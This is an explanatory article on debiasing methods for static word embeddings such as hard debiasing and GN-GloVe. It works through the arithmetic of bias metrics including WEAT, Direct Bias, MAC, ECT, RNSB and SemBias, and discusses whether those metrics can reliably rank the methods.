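# Evaluating Debiasing Methods for Word Embeddings: Can Bias Metrics Reliably Rank Them?

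## What are word embeddings, and what does debiasing change in them?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, usually a list of 50 to 300 numbers, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Language software needs numbers in place of words, and during the 2010s embeddings became a common way to supply them, in systems ranging from web search to CV parsing. Because the vectors are learned from large collections of human writing, they reflect its stereotypes. In many embeddings, "nurse" lies nearer to "she" than to "he", while "engineer" lies nearer to "he". Debiasing methods change the vectors, or how they are trained, to weaken such associations. Bias metrics then measure the associations that remain, and researchers use the scores to judge which method worked best. Since about 2019, other researchers have questioned whether the metrics are reliable enough for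 this.

Most of this work concerns static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. Large language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word and have replaced static embeddings in much of the field. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new static embeddings on text from as late as 2024, partly because the widely used 2014 set had no entry for "covid". They consider static embeddings still useful where data or computing power is limited, and in interpretability research.

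### From co-occurrence to vectors

Two training programs produced most of the embeddings in the debiasing literature. The older is word2vec, from 2013. Its skip-gram version goes through a text word by word and learns to predict each word's neighbours. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the current word and one for when it is a neighbour. Computing the predictions exactly would require a sum over the whole vocabulary at every step, which is impractical. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) introduced negative sampling, which replaces this with the easier task of telling a real neighbour from a few random words. For a current word w, a real neighbour c and K random words n₁ to nₖ, training increases the quantity below, which *Exploring phrase-compositionality in skip-gram models* (2016) sets out in full.

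log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−nₖ · w)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Each step moves the vector of w a little towards that of its real neighbour and away from those of the random words. The vectors of two words with similar neighbours, such as "nurse" and "midwife", move in similar directions and end up close together, even if the words never appear in the same sentence.

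GloVe, by Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), starts from counts instead. The program first tallies how often each word j appears near each word i, a count written Xᵢⱼ. It then looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible and for all pairs at once,

wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ = log Xᵢⱼ

where w̃ is the vector a word has as a neighbour and the two b terms are constants belonging to each word. A weighting function keeps very frequent pairs from dominating the fit. Stanford NLP puts the aim more simply: the dot product of two word vectors should equal the logarithm of the words' probability of co-occurrence.

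The logarithm lets differences between vectors represent ratios of probabilities, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. In the standard example, with figures reproduced in a University of Illinois lecture slide, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as probable. For "water" and "fashion", which do not distinguish ice from steam, the ratios are 1.36 and 0.96. Subtracting the vector for "steam" from the vector for "ice" therefore gives a direction along which "solid" scores high, "gas" scores low and "fashion" scores near zero. Subtracting "she" from "he" gives the same kind of direction for gender.

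A word's position along such a direction reflects all the contexts in which the word appears, not just how often particular phrases occur. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what is unusual. "Nurse" still lies closer to the female words.

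### How a stereotype shows up as distance

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The double bars denote a vector's length. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because the formula divides by the lengths, they don't affect the result. Many researchers scale every vector to length one beforehand, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

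A high similarity between "nurse" and "woman" is no evidence of bias on its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that "nurse" is also fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to humans. What suggests bias is that the two distances differ. To state this exactly, researchers separate target words, which ought to be neutral between groups (names of occupations, for instance), from attribute words, which stand for the groups themselves ("he", "man" and "son" against "she", "woman" and "daughter"). Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, define the association of a word w with two attribute sets A and B as

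s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

If A holds the male words, a positive value means w leans male and a negative value means it leans female. The measure uses sets of words because single words often have several meanings, which makes the similarity between any two words noisy.

Using a rescaled version of the same quantity, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared 50 occupation words with US labour statistics and found a correlation of 0.90 between a word's female association and the share of women in the job. The female association of "nurse" is therefore partly an accurate record of who does nursing. Whether it counts as a fault depends on the use. A sociologist may want that record, while a program that sorts job applications should not act on it. The "ought" in the definition of target words is therefore a human judgement that no formula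 in this field provides.

Bolukbasi and colleagues work with a gender direction, the line in the vector space that they take to separate male from female words. A word's lean is then its projection on that line, meaning how far the word's vector reaches along it. A made-up example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let he = (0.6, 0.8), she = (−0.6, 0.8) and engineer = (0.28, 0.96), all of length one. The difference he − she is (1.2, 0), and dividing it by its length gives the gender direction g = (1, 0). The projection of engineer on g is

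engineer · g = 0.28 × 1 + 0.96 × 0 = 0.28

which is a lean to the male side. The cosines tell the same story: 0.936 with "he" and 0.600 with "she", so s = 0.336. For vectors of length one, s equals engineer · (he − she), and that is the projection multiplied by 1.2, the distance between "he" and "she". Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, likewise note that the two definitions match in this simple case. With larger attribute sets they can come apart, because the average difference between the sets need not run parallel to g.

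### Hard debiasing, step by step

Hard debiasing, the best-known debiasing method, comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues. It works on a finished embedding and doesn't require the text used to train it.

The first step is to find the gender direction. A single pair of words is too unreliable because words can have other uses. For example, "man" is also an exclamation and a verb ("man the station"). The method instead takes ten pairs, such as she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John and daughter–son, and computes the direction that accounts for the most variation within the pairs, called the first principal component. In a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, this component explained far more of the variation than any other, so the method treats gender as a single direction.

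Next comes neutralising. Each neutral word loses its projection on the gender direction, and the method stretches what remains back to length one:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

In the example, engineer − 0.28 × g = (0, 0.96), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. Its cosine with both "he" and "she" is now 0.8, so s falls to zero. In two dimensions, every neutral word would end up at either (0, 1) or (0, −1), but in a real embedding the other 299 dimensions keep "engineer" and "nurse" apart.

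Neutralising requires deciding which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to help pick out 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million entries. They treated all the rest as neutral. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) point out in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* that a stereotyped word keeps its bias if the classifier wrongly labels it as gender-specific. Their own method avoids such lists and uses dictionary definitions as a guide to what each vector should retain.

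The last step equalises pairs such as grandmother–grandfather. Even after "babysit" has lost its gender component, it can lie closer to "grandmother", because the two grandparents differ in more than their position on the gender line. The method averages the two vectors and strips the average of its gender component, which leaves a shared part ν. It then rebuilds both words from ν:

new word = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

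with a plus for the male word and a minus for the female one. The pair now differs only along g, where a neutral word has no component, so any neutral word has exactly the same similarity to both. The cost is the loss of some real distinctions. One can "grandfather" a regulation, for example, but not "grandmother" it.

The method did well in its developers' own tests. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 automatically generated she–he analogies to be stereotypes before debiasing, and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed, with one falling from 54.5 to 54.1 and another staying at 57.0. Soft debiasing, a gentler variant that balances removing gender against preserving the original similarities between words, removed less of the stereotyping. However, the method's mathematical guarantee covers only the word pairs that were equalised. *Lipstick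 on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much gender information can still be recovered from the other words.

### Changing the training, the text or chosen pairs

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduces GN-GloVe, which debiases vectors during training. It reserves one coordinate of each vector for gender and adds two terms to GloVe's objective. The first pushes words that are male by definition towards one end of the reserved coordinate and words that are female by definition towards the other. The second penalises neutral words for any projection on the gender direction in the remaining coordinates, and the program re-estimates that direction at the start of each pass through the data. A user who wants no gender information can drop the reserved coordinate. Because the method trains vectors from scratch, it cannot debias an existing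 embedding.

Dataset balancing changes the text that embeddings are trained on. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) reduced the proportion of sentences that fit a stereotype ("She was a talented housekeeper") relative to sentences that go against it ("He was a talented housekeeper"). They removed less than five percent of the data, then trained embeddings as usual. Counterfactual data augmentation instead balances the corpus by swapping gender pairs such as "she" and "he". *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) describes a variant that makes each substitution with probability one half. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) warn that swapping can double the training data and, when applied blindly, produces sentences such as "he gave birth".

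ATTRACT-REPEL moves chosen pairs of words within a finished embedding. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for synonyms and antonyms, not for debiasing. One term of its objective pulls synonyms together until they are closer to each other, by a set margin, than to the nearest other words in the batch. A second term similarly pushes antonyms apart, and a third keeps every vector near its starting position to preserve the rest of its meaning. To reduce bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced the antonyms with stereotyped pairs (she, housekeeper) and the synonyms with counter-stereotyped pairs (she, analyst). Reversing either this procedure or dataset balancing makes an embedding more biased. Because metrics need to be tested on a range of cases, *Analyzing Correlations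 Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) used the two methods to produce 45 embeddings with different degrees of bias.

### What a ranking claims

Practitioners need a ranking of debiasing methods to choose among them. Ranking method P above method Q means that P leaves less bias at an acceptable loss of usefulness. Usefulness matters because an embedding of random numbers would contain no stereotypes but would be worthless. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore aimed both to reduce bias and to preserve what makes the embedding useful, including legitimate gender associations such as the one between "man" and "father".

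Researchers use two kinds of metric to estimate the bias that remains after debiasing. Intrinsic metrics use only the vectors, while extrinsic metrics measure the behaviour of a system that uses them, typically as a gap in performance between groups. A common test task is coreference resolution, which involves working out which person a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", an example from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, "she" refers to the farmer. A system shows gender bias if it identifies the farmer when the pronoun is "he" but not when it is "she". Extrinsic metrics are closer to actual harm, but Schröder and colleagues warn that they can mix bias in the vectors with bias from the task itself.

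Zhao and colleagues measured both bias and usefulness when they compared GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe and with Hard-GloVe, a hard-debiased version of ordinary GloVe. Their first bias measure was the average size of occupation words' projections on the he–she line. The second was SemBias, a test with 440 questions, each asking which of four word pairs best matches "he–she". A biased embedding picks a stereotyped pair such as doctor–nurse over a correct one such as waiter–waitress. The third was the gap in coreference scores between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that defy it. They measured usefulness by accuracy on a standard analogy test.

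| Embedding | Average projection | Stereotyped pair chosen (SemBias) | Coreference gap (points) | Analogy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.080 | 10.9% | 30.2 | 70.8% |
| Hard-GloVe | 0.019 | 6.4% | 15.7 | 70.8% |
| GN-GloVe | 0.052 | 1.4% | 20.5 | 68.9% |

Ordinary GloVe scores worst on all three bias measures. Hard-GloVe beats GN-GloVe on projection and the coreference gap, while GN-GloVe does better on SemBias. Two of these measures somewhat favor the method that wins on them. Hard debiasing removes projections by design, and 20 of the 22 correct pairs in SemBias contributed seed words to GN-GloVe's training. GN-GloVe still did better on the questions built from the other two pairs, selecting the stereotype 15% of the time against 27.5% for Hard-GloVe, but there are only 40 of these questions. Hard-GloVe's lead on coreference is also fragile, because GN-GloVe's gap shrinks to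 16.1 points, almost level with Hard-GloVe's, when the reserved gender coordinate is left out.

Part of the difficulty is that a bias metric can have three uses. The first is to detect whether there is any bias at all. The second is to measure how much there is, so a larger number has to mean more bias. The third is to rank embeddings, which requires only the right order, but the numbers come from different vector spaces, so the scale must not shift between them. In the example with "engineer", s was 1.2 times the projection because "he" and "she" were 1.2 apart. In an embedding where they were 0.6 apart, the same projection would give half the association, and a reader comparing the two values of s would see an improvement even though the word's lean had not changed.

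Caliskan-Islam and colleagues built the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on s(w, A, B) to detect associations. They acknowledged that similarities between word vectors have no intuitive interpretation, but said this did not matter for their purpose, because they only needed to show that the associations existed and matched human ones. Later researchers used the same test to measure how well debiasing had worked. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who call that shift "a somewhat muddy logical journey", counted 34 papers at major conferences in 2020 alone that used WEAT or its sentence-level counterpart.

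## What does each bias metric compute?

Six metrics recur in research on debiasing static embeddings: Direct Bias, WEAT, MAC, RNSB, the Embedding Coherence Test and SemBias. *WEFE* (2020), which introduces a framework for comparing such metrics, notes that they share an objective but the relationship between them is far from clear. All except WEAT and RNSB first appeared in papers that also proposed a debiasing method.

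An invented example shows how the metrics' arithmetic differs. Suppose "he" and "she" are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, and four occupations have the cosines below. Each attribute set contains only one word, so a word's association s is its cosine with "he" minus its cosine with "she".

| Word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
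| doctor | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| secretary | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.16 |

The occupations lean towards different groups, which makes this a stereotype. The four associations add up to zero, so there is no skew, which is the average lean of all the words towards one group.

### Direct Bias: the average lean

Direct Bias is the average size of the neutral words' cosines with the gender direction g. Bolukbasi and colleagues define it over a set N of neutral words as

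DirectBias = mean of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over all w in N

The vertical bars remove the sign, and a score of 0 means no bias. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1, the usual choice, a word counts in proportion to its lean. At c = 0, a word counts as 1 if it leans at all and as 0 if it doesn't, so the score is the share of neutral words with any lean. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest c = 0 for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

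In the example, the gender direction is he − she. Its length is √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5) = 1, so it needs no rescaling, and each word's cosine with it equals s. With c = 1,

DirectBias = (0.20 + 0.16 + 0.20 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.18

Bolukbasi and colleagues obtained a value of 0.08 on this metric for 327 occupations in the Google News embedding. They built the metric to show that bias was present and, as Schröder and colleagues point out, did not use it to evaluate their own debiasing method. It would have been of little use for that, because hard debiasing sets every neutral word's projection on g to zero by construction.

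Bolukbasi and colleagues also observed that gender can affect the similarity between two neutral words. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because the first two are both associated with women. Their measure of indirect bias removes the gender component from two word vectors, rescales them to length one, and computes the share of the original similarity that is lost. For "receptionist" and "softball", that share was 67%.

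### WEAT: a test that became a score

WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. For example, people sort words faster when flowers are grouped with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reused the psychologists' word lists and replaced reaction times with cosine similarities. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan describe the result as a replication of known human biases in the journal version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

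The test compares one set of target words, X, with another, Y, using the attribute sets A and B. Its null hypothesis is that X and Y do not differ in their relative similarity to A and B. The test statistic is

S = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

With engineer and doctor in X, nurse and secretary in Y, "he" in A and "she" in B,

S = (0.20 + 0.16) − (−0.20 − 0.16) = 0.72

A permutation test then checks whether an arbitrary grouping of the same words would do as well. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way and recomputes the statistic each time. Four words allow six splits:

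| First set | Second set | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| engineer, doctor | nurse, secretary | 0.72 |
| engineer, secretary | doctor, nurse | 0.08 |
| engineer, nurse | doctor, secretary | 0 |
| doctor, secretary | engineer, nurse | 0 |
| doctor, nurse | engineer, secretary | −0.08 |
| nurse, secretary | engineer, doctor | −0.72 |

The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is larger than the original split's. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' formula counts only strictly larger statistics, which gives p = 0 here. Their verbal description also counts ties, which include the original split itself, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. If ties count, a test with four target words cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however strong the stereotype. The career and family test in the original paper had eight words in each target set, which allow 12,870 splits and a p-value below 0.0001.

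The p-value says how unusual the grouping is. For the strength of the association, WEAT reports an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

1. The mean association is 0.18 in X and −0.18 in Y, a difference of 0.36.
2. The mean over all four words is 0, so the variance is the average of the squared associations: (0.0400 + 0.0256 + 0.0400 + 0.0256) / 4 = 0.0328.
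3. The standard deviation is √0.0328 = 0.181.
4. The effect size is 0.36 / 0.181 = 1.99.

This calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words. The sample version divides by one less and would give 1.72. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues state a maximum of 2.0, which fits the population version. The effect size has a maximum because the standard deviation covers both groups together, so a wider gap between them also increases the denominator. The example comes close to the maximum because the words within each group have similar associations. The effect size can be this large even when the associations are small, since halving all four would leave it at 1.99.

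A large effect size can therefore come with a high p-value, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also warns. An effect size of 0 means no difference between X and Y, and a negative one means the association is the reverse of the stereotype. If all the words have the same association, the effect size is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Researchers don't always agree on which words are the targets. In the original career and family test, men's and women's first names were the targets, and the career and family words were the attributes. Swapping the roles in the example leaves the numerator at 0.36, but the standard deviation now comes from the scores for "he" (0.18) and "she" (−0.18), so the effect size becomes 2. With one word in each target set, any difference between the two words' scores gives an effect size of 2 or −2.

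Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a WEAT effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects, compared with 1.35 in the psychological experiment. They caution that the two numbers mean different things, because WEAT's "subjects" are words, not people. A high effect size and a low p-value are still good evidence against the null hypothesis.

When a bias test is used to score a debiasing method, a low value counts as success instead of a high one. Dev and Phillips (2019) used WEAT this way in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*. The effect size was 1.623 in the original embedding, 1.221 after hard debiasing, and 1.219 after their own simpler method, which removes every word's projection on a gender direction computed from first names. But failing to find a stereotype doesn't show that the embedding is free of bias, because the test covers only the words in its lists and the grouping its users chose.

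### MAC: average distance from the groups

WEAT compares two groups at a time, which is awkward for religion or race. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended hard and soft debiasing to several groups and needed a metric to match. For a word w and attribute sets A₁ to Aₙ, they first compute the average cosine distance to each set, then average the results:

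S(w, Aⱼ) = mean of 1 − cos(w, a) over all a in Aⱼ

MAC = mean of S(w, Aⱼ) over all words w and all sets Aⱼ

MAC stands for "mean average cosine similarity", although the formula uses cosine distance. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) calls it Mean Average Cosine distance. Manzini and colleagues treat movement towards 1 as a reduction in bias. A score of 1 means that the words' cosine similarity to the groups averages zero.

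In the example, engineer has distances of 0.60 from "he" and 0.80 from "she", which average 0.70. Doctor's distances, 0.62 and 0.78, also average 0.70. Nurse and secretary have the same distances with the pronouns swapped, so MAC is 0.70. A word with a cosine of 0.30 to both pronouns would also score 0.70, because MAC averages over the groups, whereas s takes the difference between them.

*From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) uses MAC as its main metric and describes it as an extension of WEAT to more than two classes. This description is accurate about MAC's purpose but misleading about how it is calculated. Schröder and colleagues say that MAC follows a different intuition from WEAT, since it measures direct association without making a contrast.

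Manzini and colleagues trained embeddings on Reddit posts and compared MAC before and after debiasing:

| Type of bias | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six increases were statistically significant in a paired t-test. By this measure, soft debiasing did better on gender and race, and hard debiasing did better on religion. The starting values differ widely, but it would be risky to conclude that this embedding had more gender bias than racial bias, because the word lists differ and some sets of words are closer in meaning than others.

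### The Embedding Coherence Test: comparing orders

Dev and Phillips wanted to score debiasing methods without the crowd workers that Bolukbasi and colleagues had relied on, and one result was the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT). It averages the male attribute vectors into a single vector m and the female ones into f. It then ranks the target words by their similarity to m, ranks them again by their similarity to f, and compares the two orders:

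ECT = Spearman correlation between the ranks of cos(m, w) and the ranks of cos(f, w)

If "doctor" is the second-closest profession to both the male and the female words, the test finds no bias in its position. Dev and Phillips chose ranks over exact distances because distances also depend on aspects of meaning unrelated to gender. The score ranges from 1 when the two rankings are identical, which indicates the least bias, to −1 when they are exactly opposite (*VERB*, 2021).

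In the example, the order of closeness to "he" is engineer, doctor, secretary, nurse. For "she" it is nurse, secretary, doctor, engineer. The ranks of the four words differ by 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the squares of these differences add up to 20. For n words without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), so

ECT = 1 − (6 × 20) / (4 × 15) = −1

This is the worst possible score. Real embeddings usually score far higher, probably because some professions are closer than others to words for people of either gender. Dev and Phillips's original embedding scored 0.798, which rose to 0.917 after hard debiasing. Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023), in *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*, found that GloVe scored 0.976 on career words before any debiasing. On a list of eight words, a score of 0.976 means the two orders differ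 only by one swap of adjacent words, so debiasing could barely raise the score.

Dev and Phillips paired the ECT with an Embedding Quality Test, which checks whether "man is to woman as doctor is to…" returns a plural or synonym of "doctor". *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) applies both tests to embeddings debiased for combinations of social identities.

### RNSB: predicted negative sentiment

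Cosines do not show how an embedding might lead a program to discriminate. In *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), Sweeney and Najafian proposed Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), a metric that comes closer to showing this and can also handle any number of groups.

The method trains a logistic regression classifier, a simple statistical model, to tell positive from negative words using their vectors. The training words come from a published sentiment lexicon. The classifier then receives the vectors of identity terms, such as names of nationalities or religions, and estimates the probability that each is a negative word. These terms should be neutral, so none ought to look more negative than the rest. If f(kᵢ) is the estimate for term i out of t terms, RNSB rescales the estimates to add up to one and measures how far they are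 from equal shares:

pᵢ = f(kᵢ) / (f(k₁) + … + f(kₜ))

RNSB = sum of pᵢ × log(t × pᵢ) over all t terms

The second formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when all the shares are equal, which counts as no bias.

The four occupations cannot supply an RNSB value, because the example contains no sentiment words. Suppose instead that a classifier gives one group's term a 0.60 probability of being negative and another's 0.20. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and with natural logarithms

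RNSB = 0.75 × log 1.5 + 0.25 × log 0.5 = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131

Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 would give the same score, because only their proportions matter. The maximum score is log t, which grows with the number of terms, so scores for lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

Sweeney and Najafian intended RNSB for choosing between embeddings, which requires ranking them. For national origin, they obtained scores of 0.6225 for GloVe, 0.1945 for word2vec and 0.0102 for ConceptNet, an embedding that combines several sources. For religion, the scores were 0.3692, 0.1026 and 0.0291, in the same order. RNSB relies on the assumption that the sentiment lexicon is unbiased. They kept the classifier simple to limit any bias it might add.

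### SemBias: choosing an analogy

Zhao and colleagues built SemBias to test whether an embedding can tell gender by definition from gender by stereotype. Besides a definitional pair (waiter–waitress) and a stereotyped pair (doctor–nurse), each question offers two pairs unrelated to gender, such as dog–cat and cup–lid. The 440 questions combine 22 definitional pairs with 20 stereotyped ones. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) scores each pair (a, b) by

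cos(he − she, a − b)

The highest-scoring pair is the embedding's answer. The results are the percentages of answers that are definitional, stereotyped or neither, and the ideal is 100% definitional and 0% stereotyped.

The score for engineer–nurse depends on how similar the two occupations are to each other, as well as on how far each word leans towards a gender. The dot product of he − she and engineer − nurse is 0.20 − (−0.20) = 0.40. Converting this to a cosine also requires the length of engineer − nurse, which shrinks as the two words become more similar. If their cosine is 0.5, the length is 1 and the score is 0.40. If their cosine is 0.8, the length is 0.63 and the score rises to 0.63, although neither word leans any further towards a gender. In either case, whether the answer is stereotyped depends on the other three pairs in the question.

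A low percentage of stereotyped answers therefore requires the embedding to keep some gender information. An embedding that guessed at random would choose 25% definitional pairs, 25% stereotyped pairs and 50% unrelated ones. Hard-GloVe came very close to this on the 40 questions that use definitional pairs outside GN-GloVe's training words:

| Embedding | Definitional | Stereotyped | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
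| GloVe | 57.5% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Hard-GloVe | 25.0% | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| GN-GloVe | 75.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

Hard-GloVe's near-random pattern suggests that hard debiasing removed the information needed to recognise the right answer. Its 27.5% alone would look like more stereotyping than ordinary GloVe's 20%, so all three percentages are needed to interpret the result. Fersini and colleagues report SemBias results under a different name, the "Bias Analogy Test".

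### Inputs and signs

The metrics require different inputs, even when they address the same stereotype. WEAT requires the target words to be split into two groups, so the user must decide in advance which occupations are stereotypically male. The ECT takes the target words as a single list. According to its documentation, AllenNLP, a software library for language processing, takes four sets of vectors for WEAT and three for the ECT. The documentation calls the gender words the targets, whereas here the targets are the occupations.

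The metrics also differ in whether they keep the sign of a bias, which shows which group the words lean towards. The sign matters when debiasing reverses a bias. In word2vec, Fersini and colleagues measured a WEAT score of 0.35 for career and family words before debiasing and −0.12 after soft debiasing. The association became weaker and changed direction, but a metric that drops the sign would have shown only that it became weaker.

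| Metric | Input besides the embedding | Value read as "no bias" | Four-occupation example | Keeps the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Bias | Neutral words and a gender direction | 0 | 0.18 | No |
| WEAT effect size | Two sets of target words and two sets of attribute words | 0 | 1.99 | Yes, for X relative to Y |
| MAC | One set of target words and two or more sets of attribute words | 1 | 0.70 | No |
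| ECT | One set of target words and two sets of attribute words | 1 | −1 | No |
| RNSB | Identity terms and labelled sentiment words | 0 | Needs sentiment words | No, but the shares behind the score show which group looks more negative |
| SemBias | "He", "she" and a fixed set of word-pair questions | 100% definitional, 0% stereotyped | Needs complete questions | Partly, as it counts only stereotypes in the expected direction |

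## Why can a metric miss a skew or a small remaining bias?

Debiasing rarely removes every association between target words and groups. It may leave a lean that all the target words share, or it may leave low-level bias, which is either a faint version of the original stereotype or a strong lean in a few words. WEAT and Direct Bias were first used to show that untreated embeddings contain bias, and neither is well suited to judging what remains after debiasing. WEAT can give a perfect score to an embedding in which every occupation leans male, and close to the worst score to one with hardly any lean left.

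### A lean that all the words share

A program that refers to everyone as "he" is heavily biased, but it does not stereotype, because it treats engineers and nurses alike. *Stereotype and Skew* (De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to distinguish two forms of bias. A stereotype is a difference among the target words, such as "engineer" leaning male and "nurse" leaning female. A skew is an average lean of all the target words towards one group.

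They measured both in language models with WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in various occupations. They hid the pronoun in each sentence and noted whether the model considered "he" or "she" more probable. In one version of the sentences the expected pronoun fits the stereotype for the occupation, and in the other it defies it. They scored the answers with F1, a measure of accuracy that takes into account both wrong choices of a pronoun and missed ones. The two forms of bias are then

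stereotype = average gap in F1 between the two versions of the sentences, taken over both pronouns

skew = average gap in F1 between "he" and "she", taken over both versions

Reducing one form can increase the other. RoBERTa, a language model, had a strong stereotype and little skew. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues applied a correction that divides the probability of each pronoun by its probability in the same sentence with the occupations hidden. They had designed it to reduce skew, but it did the opposite:

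| Model | Stereotype (points) | Skew (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 32.8 | 9.2 |
| RoBERTa after the correction | 12.9 | 46.6 |
| BERT trained further on ordinary text | 7.9 | 57.2 |
| BERT trained further on gender-swapped text | 0.1 | 49.8 |

The two rows for BERT, an older language model, come from the F1 scores in the paper. The paper's own table reverses the two kinds of bias for these models, and its text accordingly says that gender-swapping removed the skew, but the F1 scores don't support that. After training on the swapped text, BERT scored about 65 for "he" and 15 for "she" on both versions of the sentences, which is a large skew with almost no stereotype. A metric that measured only stereotypes would have given this model a nearly perfect score.

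These models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, and the scores come from pronoun choices instead of cosines. In their earlier paper, Schröder and colleagues applied the distinction between skew and stereotype to vectors. The association s is a word's average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words. A set of target words is skewed if the mean of s is not zero, and stereotyped if s differs from word to word.

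### Two requirements for measuring an amount of bias

In *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) ask what a metric must do for its scores to show how much bias there is. Under their strict definition, a target word is biased if it is more similar, on average, to one group's attribute words than to another's, and a set of target words is biased if even one word in it is. Biases in opposite directions don't cancel out, because each could do harm on its own.

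A metric is unbiased-trustworthy if it reports "no bias" exactly when every target word is equally similar to every group. If b₀ is the value that stands for no bias, T is the set of target words, and s(t, Aᵢ) is the average cosine similarity of word t to the attribute words of group i, the requirement is

b(T, A) = b₀ if and only if s(t, Aᵢ) = s(t, Aⱼ) for every word t in T and every pair of groups i and j

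The phrase "if and only if" means that a metric must report bias whenever at least one word leans and report none when no word does. It must therefore detect both skew and stereotype. Words can lean on average only if at least one of them leans, and two words can have different associations only if at least one association differs from zero.

A metric is magnitude-comparable if its highest and lowest possible values do not depend on where the attribute words lie. For a fixed number of target words,

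highest possible b(T, A) = b_max and lowest possible b(T, A) = b_min, for every choice of A

This keeps the scale the same across embeddings, even though "he" and "she" have different positions in each and debiasing can move them.

The association s meets one requirement and fails the other. It is zero exactly when the two similarities are equal, so it is unbiased-trustworthy for a single word. To see why it is not magnitude-comparable, scale every attribute vector to length one and let â be the average of the male vectors and b̂ the average of the female ones. Then

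s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible association is ‖â − b̂‖, the distance between the two averages. In the example with four occupations, "he" and "she" are 60 degrees apart, so this distance is exactly 1. Schröder and colleagues calculated it for ten language models, using 25 words per gender, and list values from 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 for XLNet. The XLNet value can't be right under their definition, because an average of vectors of length one has a length of at most 1, so two such averages can be at most 2 apart. Perhaps the calculation skipped scaling the vectors to length one, in which case the other values may also be wrong, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

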